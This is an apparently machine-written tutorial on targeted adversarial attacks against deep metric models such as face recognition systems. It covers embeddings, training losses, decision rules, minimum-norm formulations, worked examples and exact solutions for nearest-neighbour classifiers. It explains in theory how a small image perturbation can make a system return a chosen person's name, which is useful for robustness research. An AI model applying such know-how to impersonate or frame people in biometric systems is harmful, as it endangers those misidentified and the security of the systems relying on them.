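# Targeted adversarial attacks on deep metric models: the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label

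## Classifying by distance in a learned embedding

A face recognition system can identify the person in a photograph by comparing it with a gallery of photographs of named people. A neural network turns each photograph into a short vector of numbers, and the system compares these vectors rather than pixels. It returns the name attached to the gallery photograph whose vector is closest to that of the new photograph. This works if photographs of the same person get nearby vectors and photographs of different people get distant ones. A network trained to produce such vectors is called a deep metric model. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) calls metric learning the dominant training method for face recognition. Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, list image retrieval, recognising a previously seen pedestrian, and detecting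 phishing websites as other uses.

Altering the new photograph slightly also moves its vector. If the vector lands near the vectors of another person's pictures, the system returns the wrong name. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong name. The smallest alteration that produces it depends on the network, which examples the system has stored, and how it turns distances into a label.

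### Embeddings and distances

The network maps an input $x$ to a vector $f(x)$, called the embedding of $x$. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a system that takes a tight crop of a face and produces an embedding of 128 numbers. The distance between two embeddings is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. FaceNet uses the squared distance, which ranks pairs in the same order.

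Its last step divides every embedding by its own length. All embeddings then have length 1 and lie on the surface of a sphere, where only direction matters. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$ with an angle $\theta$ between them,

$$\|u-v\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,u\cdot v=2-2\cos\theta .$$

The squared distance therefore runs from 0, for embeddings that point the same way, to 4, for those that point in opposite directions. Sorting a gallery by increasing distance gives the same order as sorting it by decreasing cosine. Papers use both scales. A squared distance of 1.1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees.

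### Training on pairs and triplets

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, gave the contrastive loss its usual form. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and this one looks at two inputs at a time. If $D$ is the distance between their embeddings, the loss is $\tfrac12 D^2$ when the inputs share a class and $\tfrac12\max(0,\,m-D)^2$ when they do not. The number $m$ is the margin. With $m=1$, two different people at distance 0.6 add 0.08 to the loss, and two at distance 1.2 add nothing. Hadsell and colleagues compare this to springs: one kind always pulls same-class points together, the other pushes different-class points apart but goes slack at distance $m$. The push is essential, because with pulling alone the network could bring the loss to zero by sending every input to the same point. (Panum and colleagues print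 the different-class term without the cut-off at zero. Read literally, that version keeps pushing pairs that are already far apart.)

The triplet loss, which Schroff and colleagues used for FaceNet, compares two distances. Each triplet has an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ from the same class and a negative $n$ from another class, and the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2-\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2+m\bigr).$$

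The triplet loss reaches zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin, which FaceNet sets at 0.2. It doesn't require the positive to be close in absolute terms. Most random triplets already meet the condition and contribute nothing to training, so Schroff and colleagues searched batches of around 1,800 faces for negatives close to the anchor. Choosing the closest ones could make the model map every face to the same point early in training, so they used "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is but still inside the margin.

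Contrastive loss can produce tighter classes than triplet loss. In *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, Zeng (2025) trained the same small network with each loss on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured how far embeddings scatter around their class average. The mean variance was 0.0030 with contrastive loss and 0.0059 with triplet loss. Zeng attributes the difference to contrastive loss continuing to act on every pair after the margin is met. According to the formula, it continues to act only on same-class pairs, but that is enough to explain the tighter clusters.

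Both losses use labels only to determine whether two inputs share one. The network therefore learns which differences between photographs to ignore (lighting, pose) and which to keep, rather than a list of people, and this can carry over to people who were absent from training. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun (2005), in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, gave this as the reason for learning a distance, since ordinary classifiers need every category, and examples of it, in advance. They trained on 140,000 pairs of face images and tested on 40 people who were not in the training data. In a talk the following year, *Learning Similarity Metrics with Invariances*, LeCun, Hadsell and Chopra (2006) noted that a handful of stored samples is enough to add a new category. Whether the learning carries over is an empirical question, however, because training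 constrains distances between training inputs, and neither formula guarantees sensible distances for anyone else.

### From distances to a label

The stored examples with their labels form the reference set, $A=\{(a_1,c_1),\dots,(a_k,c_k)\}$. Some papers call its members anchors, which has nothing to do with the anchor of a triplet. The reference set is separate from the training data. Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Face-Off*, give the example of tagged photographs on Facebook. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, points out what this means for an attacker: the system has computed the reference embeddings beforehand, so of the two embeddings in each distance the attacker can move only one. (Some applications have no reference set and simply cluster unlabelled inputs. There an attacker may be able to move both.)

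The nearest-reference rule gives a new input $x$ the label of the reference example whose embedding is closest to $f(x)$. Panum and colleagues use this rule and break ties at random.

The centroid rule first averages the reference embeddings of each label,

$$\beta_c=\frac{1}{|A_c|}\sum_{a\in A_c} f(a),$$

where $A_c$ is the set of references with label $c$. The input gets the label whose average is closest. Chandrasekaran and colleagues model face recognition services in this way.

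Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a photograph shows the person it is supposed to show. The system declares a match if the similarity is above a verification threshold or, equivalently, if the distance is below a corresponding threshold. Chopra and colleagues compare the new image with all available images of the claimed person and test the smallest distance. For one set of face pairs that vary in pose and lighting, Schroff and colleagues report that a threshold of 1.1 on the squared distance classifies every pair correctly. In general, the threshold is a compromise, because loosening it accepts more genuine pairs but also more impostors.

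These rules can disagree about the same embedding. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the new photograph lands at $(1,0)$. Ana has two references, at $(0.96,\,0.28)$ and $(-0.6,\,0.8)$, the second perhaps from a bad photograph. Ben has two at $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.8)$. The nearest-reference rule returns Ana, because her closest reference is at squared distance $2-2(0.96)=0.08$ and Ben's is at 0.40. The centroid rule returns Ben, because Ana's average, $(0.18,\,0.54)$, is at squared distance 0.96 and Ben's, $(0.7,\,-0.7)$, is at 0.58. Verification with a threshold of 1.1 would accept the photograph as either person. An attacker who wants the label "Ben" therefore needs to perturb the photograph only under the nearest-reference rule.

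An ordinary classifier has no reference set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a network that computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability. The number of classes is fixed when training starts. FaceNet's training data covered about 8 million people, so a classifier for them would need about 8 million logits and would have no logit for a new person. A metric model can include a new person once somebody adds their photograph to the reference set.

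Classifying by distance is mathematically similar to using an ordinary classifier. The last layer of a typical classifier takes the dot product of a feature vector with one weight vector per class and adds a constant. When embeddings have length 1, the nearest reference is the one with the largest dot product $f(x)\cdot f(a_j)$, so each reference embedding acts as a weight vector. A classifier's weight vectors are learned in training and then fixed, whereas a metric model's come from stored examples. Adding or deleting an example can therefore change an input's label, and the perturbation an attacker needs, without changing the network.

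The usual measure of accuracy follows from the nearest-reference rule. Recall at 1 is the share of test examples whose nearest neighbour among the other test examples has the same label:

$$\text{R@1}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[y_i=y_{nn(i)}\bigr],$$

where $nn(i)$ is the example closest to example $i$, itself excluded. Every test example is thus a query once and a reference the rest of the time. The task can be hard. One standard dataset, SOP, has 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products from eBay listings. Panum and colleagues trained on half of the products and tested on the other half, so a typical query had about four correct neighbours among some 60,000 images. Their model with contrastive loss still reached 71.8%.

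Triplet loss reached 69.6%. The two losses scored 59.1% and 59.3% on the CUB200 bird photographs, and both scored 74.0% on the CARS196 car photographs. Zeng found triplet loss ahead on birds (34.2% against 31.5%) and on cars (29.8% against 25.4%), and recommends it for fine distinctions. But Zeng kept the image network frozen and trained only a new output layer, whereas Panum and colleagues started from a pre-trained network and trained it further. Scores differ far more between the two studies than between the losses, and neither study supports a general ranking of the losses.

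### The size of a perturbation and the attacker's access

A perturbation is a change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an input $x$, so that the model receives $x+\delta$. If $\delta$ is small and the model gives a wrong label, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example. The size of $\delta$ is measured on the input, for instance in pixel values between 0 and 1, but the label depends on distances between embeddings, and a tiny $\delta$ can move an embedding a long way.

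Researchers measure that size with a norm, whose general formula is $\|\delta\|_p=\bigl(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\bigr)^{1/p}$. Setting $p=1$ gives the sum of the absolute changes, and $p=2$ gives the Euclidean length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. The $\ell_0$ "norm" counts the entries that change, although for colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than separate colour values. The table gives these norms for a perturbation of four values and for a more even one.

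| Norm | $\delta=(0.03,\,-0.04,\,0,\,0)$ | $\delta'=(0.02,\,0.02,\,0.02,\,0.02)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 2 | 4 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The perturbation $\delta$ is smaller than $\delta'$ under $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ but larger under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, so "the smallest perturbation" is defined only once a norm is specified. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack algorithms, that the changes are sparse under $\ell_0$ and become increasingly dense through $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$.

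Perturbation sizes in different norms are also hard to compare directly. Panum and colleagues test with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01 and an $\ell_2$ limit of 4, which allow about the same change when it is spread evenly across an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.01 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 3.9. The $\ell_2$ limit also allows larger changes to fewer values. Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work that treats such norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to people, but add that no distance metric measures this perfectly.

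An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, takes to include its architecture and training data. The attacker can therefore compute how each pixel affects the embedding and change the pixels accordingly. NIST says the main reason to study such a generous assumption is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model, but can often submit inputs and see the scores, or at least the labels. An attacker who can't do this can compute a perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers.

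An attacker can know two parts of a metric model, the network and the reference set. Someone who has downloaded a public face network may not know whose photographs a particular system compares against, or which photographs of those people it uses. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for partial knowledge, but the term doesn't indicate which part is missing, so a description of an attack on a metric model should state what the attacker knows about each.

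NIST traces adversarial examples to 2004 work on linear spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported them for deep image classifiers and coined the term. Research on metric models came later and remained scarce for years. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noted in 2020 that little had been published on attacking them, and in 2021 Panum and colleagues found only a few studies, with contradictory results. As late as January 2025, Ke wrote that the contest between attackers and defenders was mainly about classifiers. *Beyond Decision Boundaries* (2026), one of the more recent papers, deals with attacks on contrastive embeddings.

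## Stating the targeted attack as a minimisation problem

An attacker who wants a face recognition system to return "Ben" starts from a photograph of someone else and tries to change it as little as possible. This is harder than submitting a photograph of Ben. Szegedy and colleagues stated this minimisation problem for ordinary classifiers in 2013. The version for metric models has the same objective but a different rule for assigning the label.

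### From classifiers to metric models

Let $F(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to an image $x$, whose $m$ pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For a chosen label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues look for the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x+r)=l,\qquad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The first constraint is the attacker's goal. The second keeps the result a valid image, since a pixel that is already at 1 can't get any brighter. Dropping the second constraint might allow a smaller perturbation, but the result might be impossible to store as an image. Szegedy and colleagues write $D(x,l)$ for the closest image to $x$ that gets the label $l$. If several images are equally close, they pick one arbitrarily. They note that finding the closest image exactly is hard in general. The formulation has barely changed since. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from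 the same objective and the same two constraints.

For a metric model, Panum and colleagues write the targeted attack as

$$\min_\delta\ \mu(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad lb(A,\,z+\delta)=t .$$

Here $z$ is the input under attack, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $A$ is the reference set. The function $lb$ returns the label under the nearest-reference rule, and $\mu$ measures the size of the perturbation, usually with a norm. The target label $t$ must differ from $lb(A,z)$, because otherwise $\delta=0$ solves the problem. The untargeted attack has the same objective and a looser constraint, $lb(A,z+\delta)\neq lb(A,z)$.

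Panum and colleagues let $\delta$ range over the input space, for which they give $\mathbb R^n$ as an example, and don't state a separate valid-pixel constraint. Images need one, and it must apply to the sum, so that $z+\delta\in[0,1]^n$. Restricting $\delta$ itself to values between 0 and 1 would let the attacker brighten pixels but not darken them.

Their untargeted constraint compares the new label with the model's current label, which may already be wrong. Other work, such as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compares it with the true label, so a photograph that the model already mislabels needs a perturbation of size zero.

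A perturbation may put the embedding exactly halfway between a reference labelled $t$ and one with another label. Panum and colleagues break such ties at random, so this perturbation gets the label $t$ only some of the time, while one that moves the embedding any closer to the $t$ reference gets it every time. Strictly, there may therefore be no smallest successful perturbation, only a limit that successful ones approach (an infimum), and "minimum" here means that limit. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, avoid exact ties by building a small gap, such as 0.00001, into their attack.

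Under the centroid rule only the constraint changes. With $\beta_c$ for the average reference embedding of label $c$, the version that Chandrasekaran and colleagues give in *Face-Off* is

$$\min_\delta\ \mu(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\min_{c}\ \|\beta_c-f(x+\delta)\|=t .$$

For verification against a reference photograph $a$, the constraint becomes

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(a)\|^2<\tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold on the squared distance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark for face recognition, call this attack impersonation. It starts from photographs of two different people. The opposite attack, dodging, starts from two photographs of the same person and tries to push the distance above the threshold.

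Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, state all of these cases as one problem. They minimise the distance between the original and altered images while requiring a criterion to equal 1, its value when the attack succeeds. Only the criterion differs between verification and identification, or between dodging and impersonation. For impersonation, they start the search at a photograph of the target person, which already meets the criterion, and move towards the original image.

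That starting point also shows that the problem usually has a solution. Under the nearest-reference rule, replacing $z$ with one of the target's reference photographs produces the target's label unless someone else's reference photograph has exactly the same embedding, so the minimum is no larger than the distance between the two images. The centroid rule does not guarantee this, because an unusual photograph of Ben may lie closer to Ana's average than to Ben's.

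### What the target region looks like

Every version above has the form

$$\min_\delta\ \mu(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(z+\delta)\in T_t,\qquad z+\delta\in[0,1]^n ,$$

where the target region $T_t$ is the set of embeddings that get the label $t$. The reference embeddings and the decision rule fix the shape of $T_t$. The network also determines how far a given change to the image moves the embedding.

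Under the nearest-reference rule, each reference has a cell around it that contains every point closer to that reference than to any other. These are Voronoi cells. Write $p_i=f(a_i)$ for the reference embeddings. A point $u$ lies in the cell of $p_j$ if $\|u-p_j\|^2\le\|u-p_i\|^2$ for every other $i$. The term $\|u\|^2$ cancels, which leaves

$$2\,u\cdot(p_i-p_j)\ \le\ \|p_i\|^2-\|p_j\|^2 .$$

Each condition is linear in $u$, so a cell has flat sides. For embeddings of length 1, the right-hand side is zero, so every side lies on a plane through the centre of the sphere.

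The region for label $t$ is the union of the cells around all of its references. If Ben has five reference photographs, his region consists of five cells. They may all touch, or one of them may sit on its own among other people's cells because it comes from an old or badly lit photograph. The attacker can aim at whichever cell is cheapest to reach. (Some systems take a vote among the $k$ nearest references. The number of cells to consider then grows exponentially with $k$, as Sitawarin and Wagner point out.)

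The centroid rule gives each label a single cell, around the average of its references. An isolated reference no longer has its own cell, though it still shifts the average towards itself.

A verification threshold defines a ball around the reference embedding or, when embeddings have length 1, a round cap on the sphere. These caps can be very large. Yang and colleagues tested 15 openly available or newly trained face models, and for each they chose the threshold that worked best on LFW, a standard set of face photographs. Their thresholds on the squared distance run from 1.083 to 1.683, so the caps extend about 63 to 81 degrees from the reference in every direction. A cap of 90 degrees would cover half the sphere.

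At every one of those thresholds, the caps of two people overlap when their reference embeddings are at right angles to each other, and a photograph whose embedding lands in the overlap matches both people. An attacker can therefore pass as Ben while the system still recognises Ana. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports dodging and impersonation success separately for the same attacks, and aims to improve dodging without losing impersonation.

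The flat sides and round caps exist only in embedding space. The set of images whose embeddings fall in $T_t$ can have almost any shape, because the network maps images to embeddings nonlinearly. According to Sitawarin and Wagner, an exact method for plain nearest-neighbour classifiers fails once a neural network computes the vectors, because linear constraints on the embedding don't translate into linear constraints on the pixels.

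### A worked example in two dimensions

The effect of the reference set is easiest to see when the network returns its input unchanged, so that $f(x)=x$. Suppose that inputs have two coordinates and that the references are A at $(0,0)$, B at $(4,0)$ and C at $(0,6)$. The input is $(1,0)$, which gets the label A. The size of a perturbation is its $\ell_2$ norm, and there are no limits on the coordinates.

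To get the label B, the attacker must cross the line halfway between A and B, where the first coordinate is 2. The nearest point on it is $(2,0)$, a distance of 1 from the input. For C, the halfway line is where the second coordinate is 3, and the nearest point is $(1,3)$, a distance of 3. Both attacks stop well short of the target's reference. Moving the input all the way to C's reference would take a distance of $\sqrt{37}\approx6.08$, about twice what is needed to get the label. Tondi and colleagues therefore optimise the point the attack aims at rather than fixing it in advance.

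Now add a second reference for C at $(2,4)$. The line halfway between A and this new reference is $x_1+2x_2=5$, and the distance from the input to it is

$$\frac{5-1}{\sqrt{1^2+2^2}}=\frac{4}{\sqrt5}\approx1.79 .$$

The nearest point on the line is $(1.8,\,1.6)$. It is 2.41 from both A and the new reference and 2.72 from B, so B is not the nearest reference there. Adding one stored photograph has reduced the size of the smallest perturbation that produces C by 40%, while the smallest that produces B still has size 1.

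With the same four references, the centroid rule replaces the two C points with their average, $(1,5)$. The halfway line is now $x_1+5x_2=13$, and the smallest perturbation that produces label C has length $12/\sqrt{26}\approx2.35$.

The network is the same in all three cases, but the smallest perturbation that produces C has size 3, 1.79 or 2.35, depending on what the system has stored and how it uses it. The minimum perturbation is therefore a property of the whole system, including the network. If the network moved the embedding ten units for every unit of change in the input, and the embeddings of the original input and the references stayed where they are, these sizes would all fall to a tenth.

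Under the nearest-reference rule, a new reference for C can only enlarge C's region, so the smallest perturbation that produces C shrinks or stays the same. A new reference for anyone else can only reduce C's region, so that perturbation grows or stays the same. Under the centroid rule, the perturbation can change in either direction, because a new photograph can move the average towards the input or away from it.

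Suppose that the attacker instead minimises the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with both C references in place. The smallest perturbation that reaches the line equidistant from A and $(2,4)$ has norm $4/3$ and ends at $(7/3,\,4/3)$. But that point is closer to B than to either of them, so the system returns B. The smallest perturbation that gives the label C has norm 1.5 and ends at $(2,\,1.5)$, where the cells of A, B and C meet. In a targeted attack, the target has to rank ahead of every other label, including those unrelated to the original photograph. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) states the goal for identification as being more similar to the target image than to the source image. In a gallery with other people in it, that condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the target ranks first.

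### When the target must also pass a threshold

A system that always returns the nearest person will put a name to strangers. Many systems therefore return nobody unless the nearest person's similarity score reaches a threshold. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a NIST evaluation, distinguishes investigation, where a human reviews a list of candidates and the threshold is effectively zero, from automatic identification, where nobody reviews the results and the threshold must be higher.

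The second requirement is an obstacle even for genuine photographs. In thousands of the NIST mugshot searches, the right person came first but scored below the threshold that some operators need. Grother and colleagues also considered a gallery of 12 million people with a threshold so strict that only one in a thousand searches for someone outside the gallery returns any name. At that threshold, the two most accurate algorithms missed 3 to 5% of the people who were in the gallery.

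The attacker's target region is now the part of the target's cells that lies within the threshold distance of the target's references. The minimum is at least as large as the minimum for either requirement alone. It can be larger than both if the smallest perturbation that meets one requirement fails the other. The table gives the $\ell_2$ perturbation sizes in the example, where the threshold is a distance of 2.5 (not squared) to the target's closest reference.

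| Rule | Cost of B | Cost of C, one reference | Cost of C, two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest reference | 1 | 3 | 1.79 |
| Nearest centroid | 1 | 3 | 2.35 |
| Distance below 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.58 | 1.62 |
| Nearest reference and distance below 2.5 | 1 | 3.58 | 1.79 |

The threshold does not increase the perturbation needed for B beyond what it takes to rank B first. When C has one reference, however, the threshold determines the size of the smallest perturbation, because the point where C starts to rank first is still too far from C to count as a match.

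The right threshold also depends on image quality. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on good photographs and applied it to badly degraded ones, where the system accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery. A perturbation that is large enough at one operator's threshold may be too small at another's, so any reported perturbation size needs to be accompanied by the threshold.

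Pangelinan and colleagues propose dropping the threshold and accepting a name only if several independently trained networks, ten in the main tests, all rank the same person first. They designed this rule to detect when someone isn't in the gallery, but it would also require an attacker to find one perturbation that puts ten different embeddings into ten different target regions. The smallest such perturbation would be at least as large as the largest of the ten minima for the individual networks.

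### Why a chosen label never costs less than the cheapest one

Write $m_t(z)$ for the smallest perturbation that gives the input $z$ the label $t$. The smallest perturbation that causes any wrong label is then

$$m_{\text{any}}(z)=\min_{t\neq lb(A,z)} m_t(z).$$

A perturbation that changes the label changes it to some particular wrong label, so the perturbations allowed in the untargeted problem are exactly those allowed in the targeted problem for at least one wrong label. The untargeted minimum is therefore the smallest of the targeted minima. In the example with one C reference, the targeted minima are 1 and 3, so the untargeted minimum is 1.

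The smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label is never smaller than the smallest one that changes the label at all, but it can be larger by any amount. Moving C's reference from $(0,6)$ to $(0,60)$ raises the minimum for C to 30 and leaves the untargeted minimum at 1. A proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label therefore covers every target, but an untargeted attack that succeeds at that size does not show whether the attacker could produce a label picked in advance.

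The identity holds for exact minima, which attack algorithms rarely find. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but "often less accurate" substitute for attacking every target and keeping the closest result. Sitawarin and Wagner say their untargeted attack would be stronger if they ran it once for each wrong class. That would take nine runs per image with ten digits, and about 11,000 runs per photograph with a gallery of 11,000 products.

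The word "targeted" can mislead, because Scionis and colleagues also run attacks towards a chosen class, but only to guide the search, and they count any wrong label as a success. The perturbation sizes from such runs are upper bounds on the untargeted minimum and aren't evidence of how large a perturbation is needed to produce the chosen class.

The identity also assumes that every input gets exactly one label. This assumption fails in verification, where regions overlap and some embeddings match nobody. In the example with a distance threshold of 2.5, passing as B requires a perturbation of 0.5, while no longer matching A requires one of 1.5. The definitions therefore don't guarantee that impersonation is harder than dodging, although Yang and colleagues write that it generally is, and that may be true for real faces.

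If the target must rank first as well as pass the threshold, each embedding again has one outcome, which can be "nobody". Dong and colleagues count a dodging attack as successful if the system names the wrong person or doesn't recognise the face. The untargeted minimum must then also consider the smallest perturbation that gets the face rejected. In the example this has size 1.80, at $(2,\,1.5)$, so naming B is still the failure that needs the smallest perturbation.

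### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

Many experiments turn the problem round. They fix a budget $\varepsilon$ and look for a perturbation within it that brings the input as close to the goal as possible. For impersonation, Yang and colleagues write

$$\min_{x'}\ \|f(x')-f(a)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The two forms contain the same information about success. A perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ can produce the label $t$ exactly when $m_t(z)\le\varepsilon$ (leaving aside ties at the boundary). For $N$ inputs $z_i$ with targets $t_i$, the largest success rate that any attack could reach at that budget is therefore

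$$S(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\bigl[m_{t_i}(z_i)\le\varepsilon\bigr].$$

The success rate, as a function of the budget $\varepsilon$, is the cumulative distribution of the minima. If four photographs have minima of 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.0, the success rate is 50% at a budget of 1 and 75% at a budget of 2. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of $\varepsilon$ instead of testing one perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues plot the complement, the share of inputs whose minimum is above $\varepsilon$.

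A minimum-norm attack on each input gives the whole curve at once, since the success rate at each budget is the fraction of inputs whose minimum falls below it. A fixed-budget attack gives one point on the curve per run. It can also find the minimum by bisection, trying a smaller budget after a success and a larger one after a failure. Yang and colleagues do this for each pair of faces, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends it as an efficient way to draw the curve. The same guide warns against reporting a success rate for an attack with no limit on size. Such an attack should always succeed, so the informative result is the size of the perturbation it needed.

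Practical attack algorithms find only upper bounds on the minimum perturbation sizes, so a measured success curve lies on or below the true one. A low curve may mean a robust model or a weak attack.

A single budget can also give the wrong ranking of two models, because their curves may cross. For any two separate sets of budgets, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows how to construct data and two classifiers so that one is more robust throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. Rankings of trained models also depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues changed $\varepsilon$ from the value used by a standard leaderboard, 17 defences for small images (CIFAR-10) moved at least five places under the $\ell_2$ norm. These results are for untargeted attacks on classifiers, but the argument about crossing curves applies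 to any distribution of minima.

The two forms also differ in a way that matters particularly for metric models. Fixed-budget attacks usually optimise a distance instead of the label, because the label changes abruptly and gives an algorithm no slope to follow. In verification against one reference photograph, this does not weaken the attack, because the label depends only on that distance. Under the nearest-reference rule, however, the attack can miss a perturbation that produces the target label. In the earlier example, C's second reference is at $(2,4)$. An $\ell_2$ budget of 1.8 is enough to produce the label C, which requires a perturbation of 1.79. But the point within the budget that is closest to $(2,4)$ is about $(1.44,\,1.75)$, which is still slightly closer to A. Moving straight towards the reference produces the label C only with a budget of 1.83.

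The objective therefore has to reflect the decision rule. For a targeted attack in *Face-Off*, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare the average distance to the target's references with the largest such distance for any other label. Read literally, their condition already holds for target B in the example before any perturbation, because B is closer to the input than C is, even though the label is A. Replacing "largest" with "smallest" corrects this slip. The corrected condition still differs slightly from their centroid rule, because the average distance to a set of points isn't the distance to their average.

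### Which label the attacker wants

A targeted result also depends on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner use three conventions. In the average case, they attack a wrong label picked at random. In the best case, they attack every wrong label and report the easiest, which is the untargeted minimum, and in the worst case they report the hardest. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view.

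In the example with one C reference, the easiest target needs a perturbation of size 1, the hardest needs one of size 3, and a random target needs one of size 2 on average. At a budget of 2, the success rate is 100% for the easiest target, 50% for a random one and zero for the hardest. These rates are for the same system and the same input, so a success rate is almost meaningless unless the choice of target is also reported. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines separate success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks.

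With many labels, even the easiest and hardest targets are estimates. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner tried 100 randomly chosen targets. A sample of that size has about a one in ten chance of including the easiest wrong class, and the same chance of including the hardest. The true easiest target may therefore need a smaller perturbation than the one they report, and the true hardest a larger one.

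The relevant convention depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to get through a door as any of fifty authorised employees can target whichever of their labels requires the smallest perturbation. The size of that perturbation lies between the untargeted minimum and the minimum for one prescribed employee. Someone who wants to frame a particular person must produce that person's label. Yang and colleagues test impersonation on pairs of photographs of different people, where the pair fixes the target, so their success rates describe an attacker who can't choose an easier one.

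In metric models, unlike ordinary classifiers, the number of stored photographs can affect how easy a person is to impersonate. Under the nearest-reference rule, a person with twenty stored photographs has a larger target region than the same person would have with one, and is at least as easy to impersonate. Choosing a target at random from the reference photographs also differs from choosing a person at random, because it picks people with many photographs more often.

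## Theory: exact solutions and lower bounds

How precisely we can determine the smallest perturbation depends mostly on the network. Standard optimisation methods find the exact minimum if the system compares raw inputs without a network, or if the embedding is a linear function of the input. For deep networks, exact solutions are feasible only at very small sizes. For larger ones, we can use an approximation based on the network's derivative, and lower bounds based on how much the network can stretch distances.

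### Nearest neighbours on raw inputs

Under the nearest-reference rule, the target region is a union of flat-sided cells, one for each reference with the label $t$. When the system compares raw inputs, these cells lie in the input space itself. An attacker can therefore find the closest point of each cell and keep the closest of them all. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, proved that this search returns the exact minimum. For a target reference $a_j$, the closest point solves

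$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z+\delta-a_j\|^2\le\|z+\delta-a_i\|^2\ \text{ for every } i \text{ with } c_i\ne t .$$

Expanding the squares turns each constraint into

$$\delta\cdot(a_j-a_i)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\bigl(\|z-a_j\|^2-\|z-a_i\|^2\bigr),$$

which is linear in $\delta$. A convex quadratic objective with linear constraints is a quadratic program, and polynomial-time algorithms for these exist. With the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, the problem becomes a linear program. Limits on pixel values are linear too, so they can join the list of constraints.

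In the earlier two-dimensional example, the input is $(1,0)$, A is at $(0,0)$, B is at $(4,0)$ and C has references at $(0,6)$ and $(2,4)$. For the reference at $(2,4)$ the constraints are

$$2\delta_1+4\delta_2\ge 8\ \text{ (closer than A)},\qquad -2\delta_1+4\delta_2\ge 4\ \text{ (closer than B)}.$$

The shortest $\delta$ that satisfies both is $(0.8,\,1.6)$, which gives the minimum of 1.79 found earlier.

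The constraints depend on the attacker's goal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) treats the untargeted problem, so it only requires the new point to be closer to $a_j$ than to any reference with the original label. A targeted attack requires the new point to be closer to $a_j$ than to every reference not labelled $t$. Yang and colleagues point out that the targeted attack has fewer programs to solve, because it searches only the cells labelled $t$. If the target person has five reference photographs, the attack requires five programs, however large the gallery.

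The untargeted version can require a great many. With the MNIST digits as the reference set, Wang and colleagues count about 54,000 programs for each test image. They sort the references by distance, solve the nearest first, and discard any program that provably can't improve on the best perturbation so far. An average of 2.53 programs per image remain, and 100 images took about three minutes in total. (The exact attack of Yang and colleagues took about 30 hours in a test that Sitawarin and Wagner ran with only 2,000 stored digits.)

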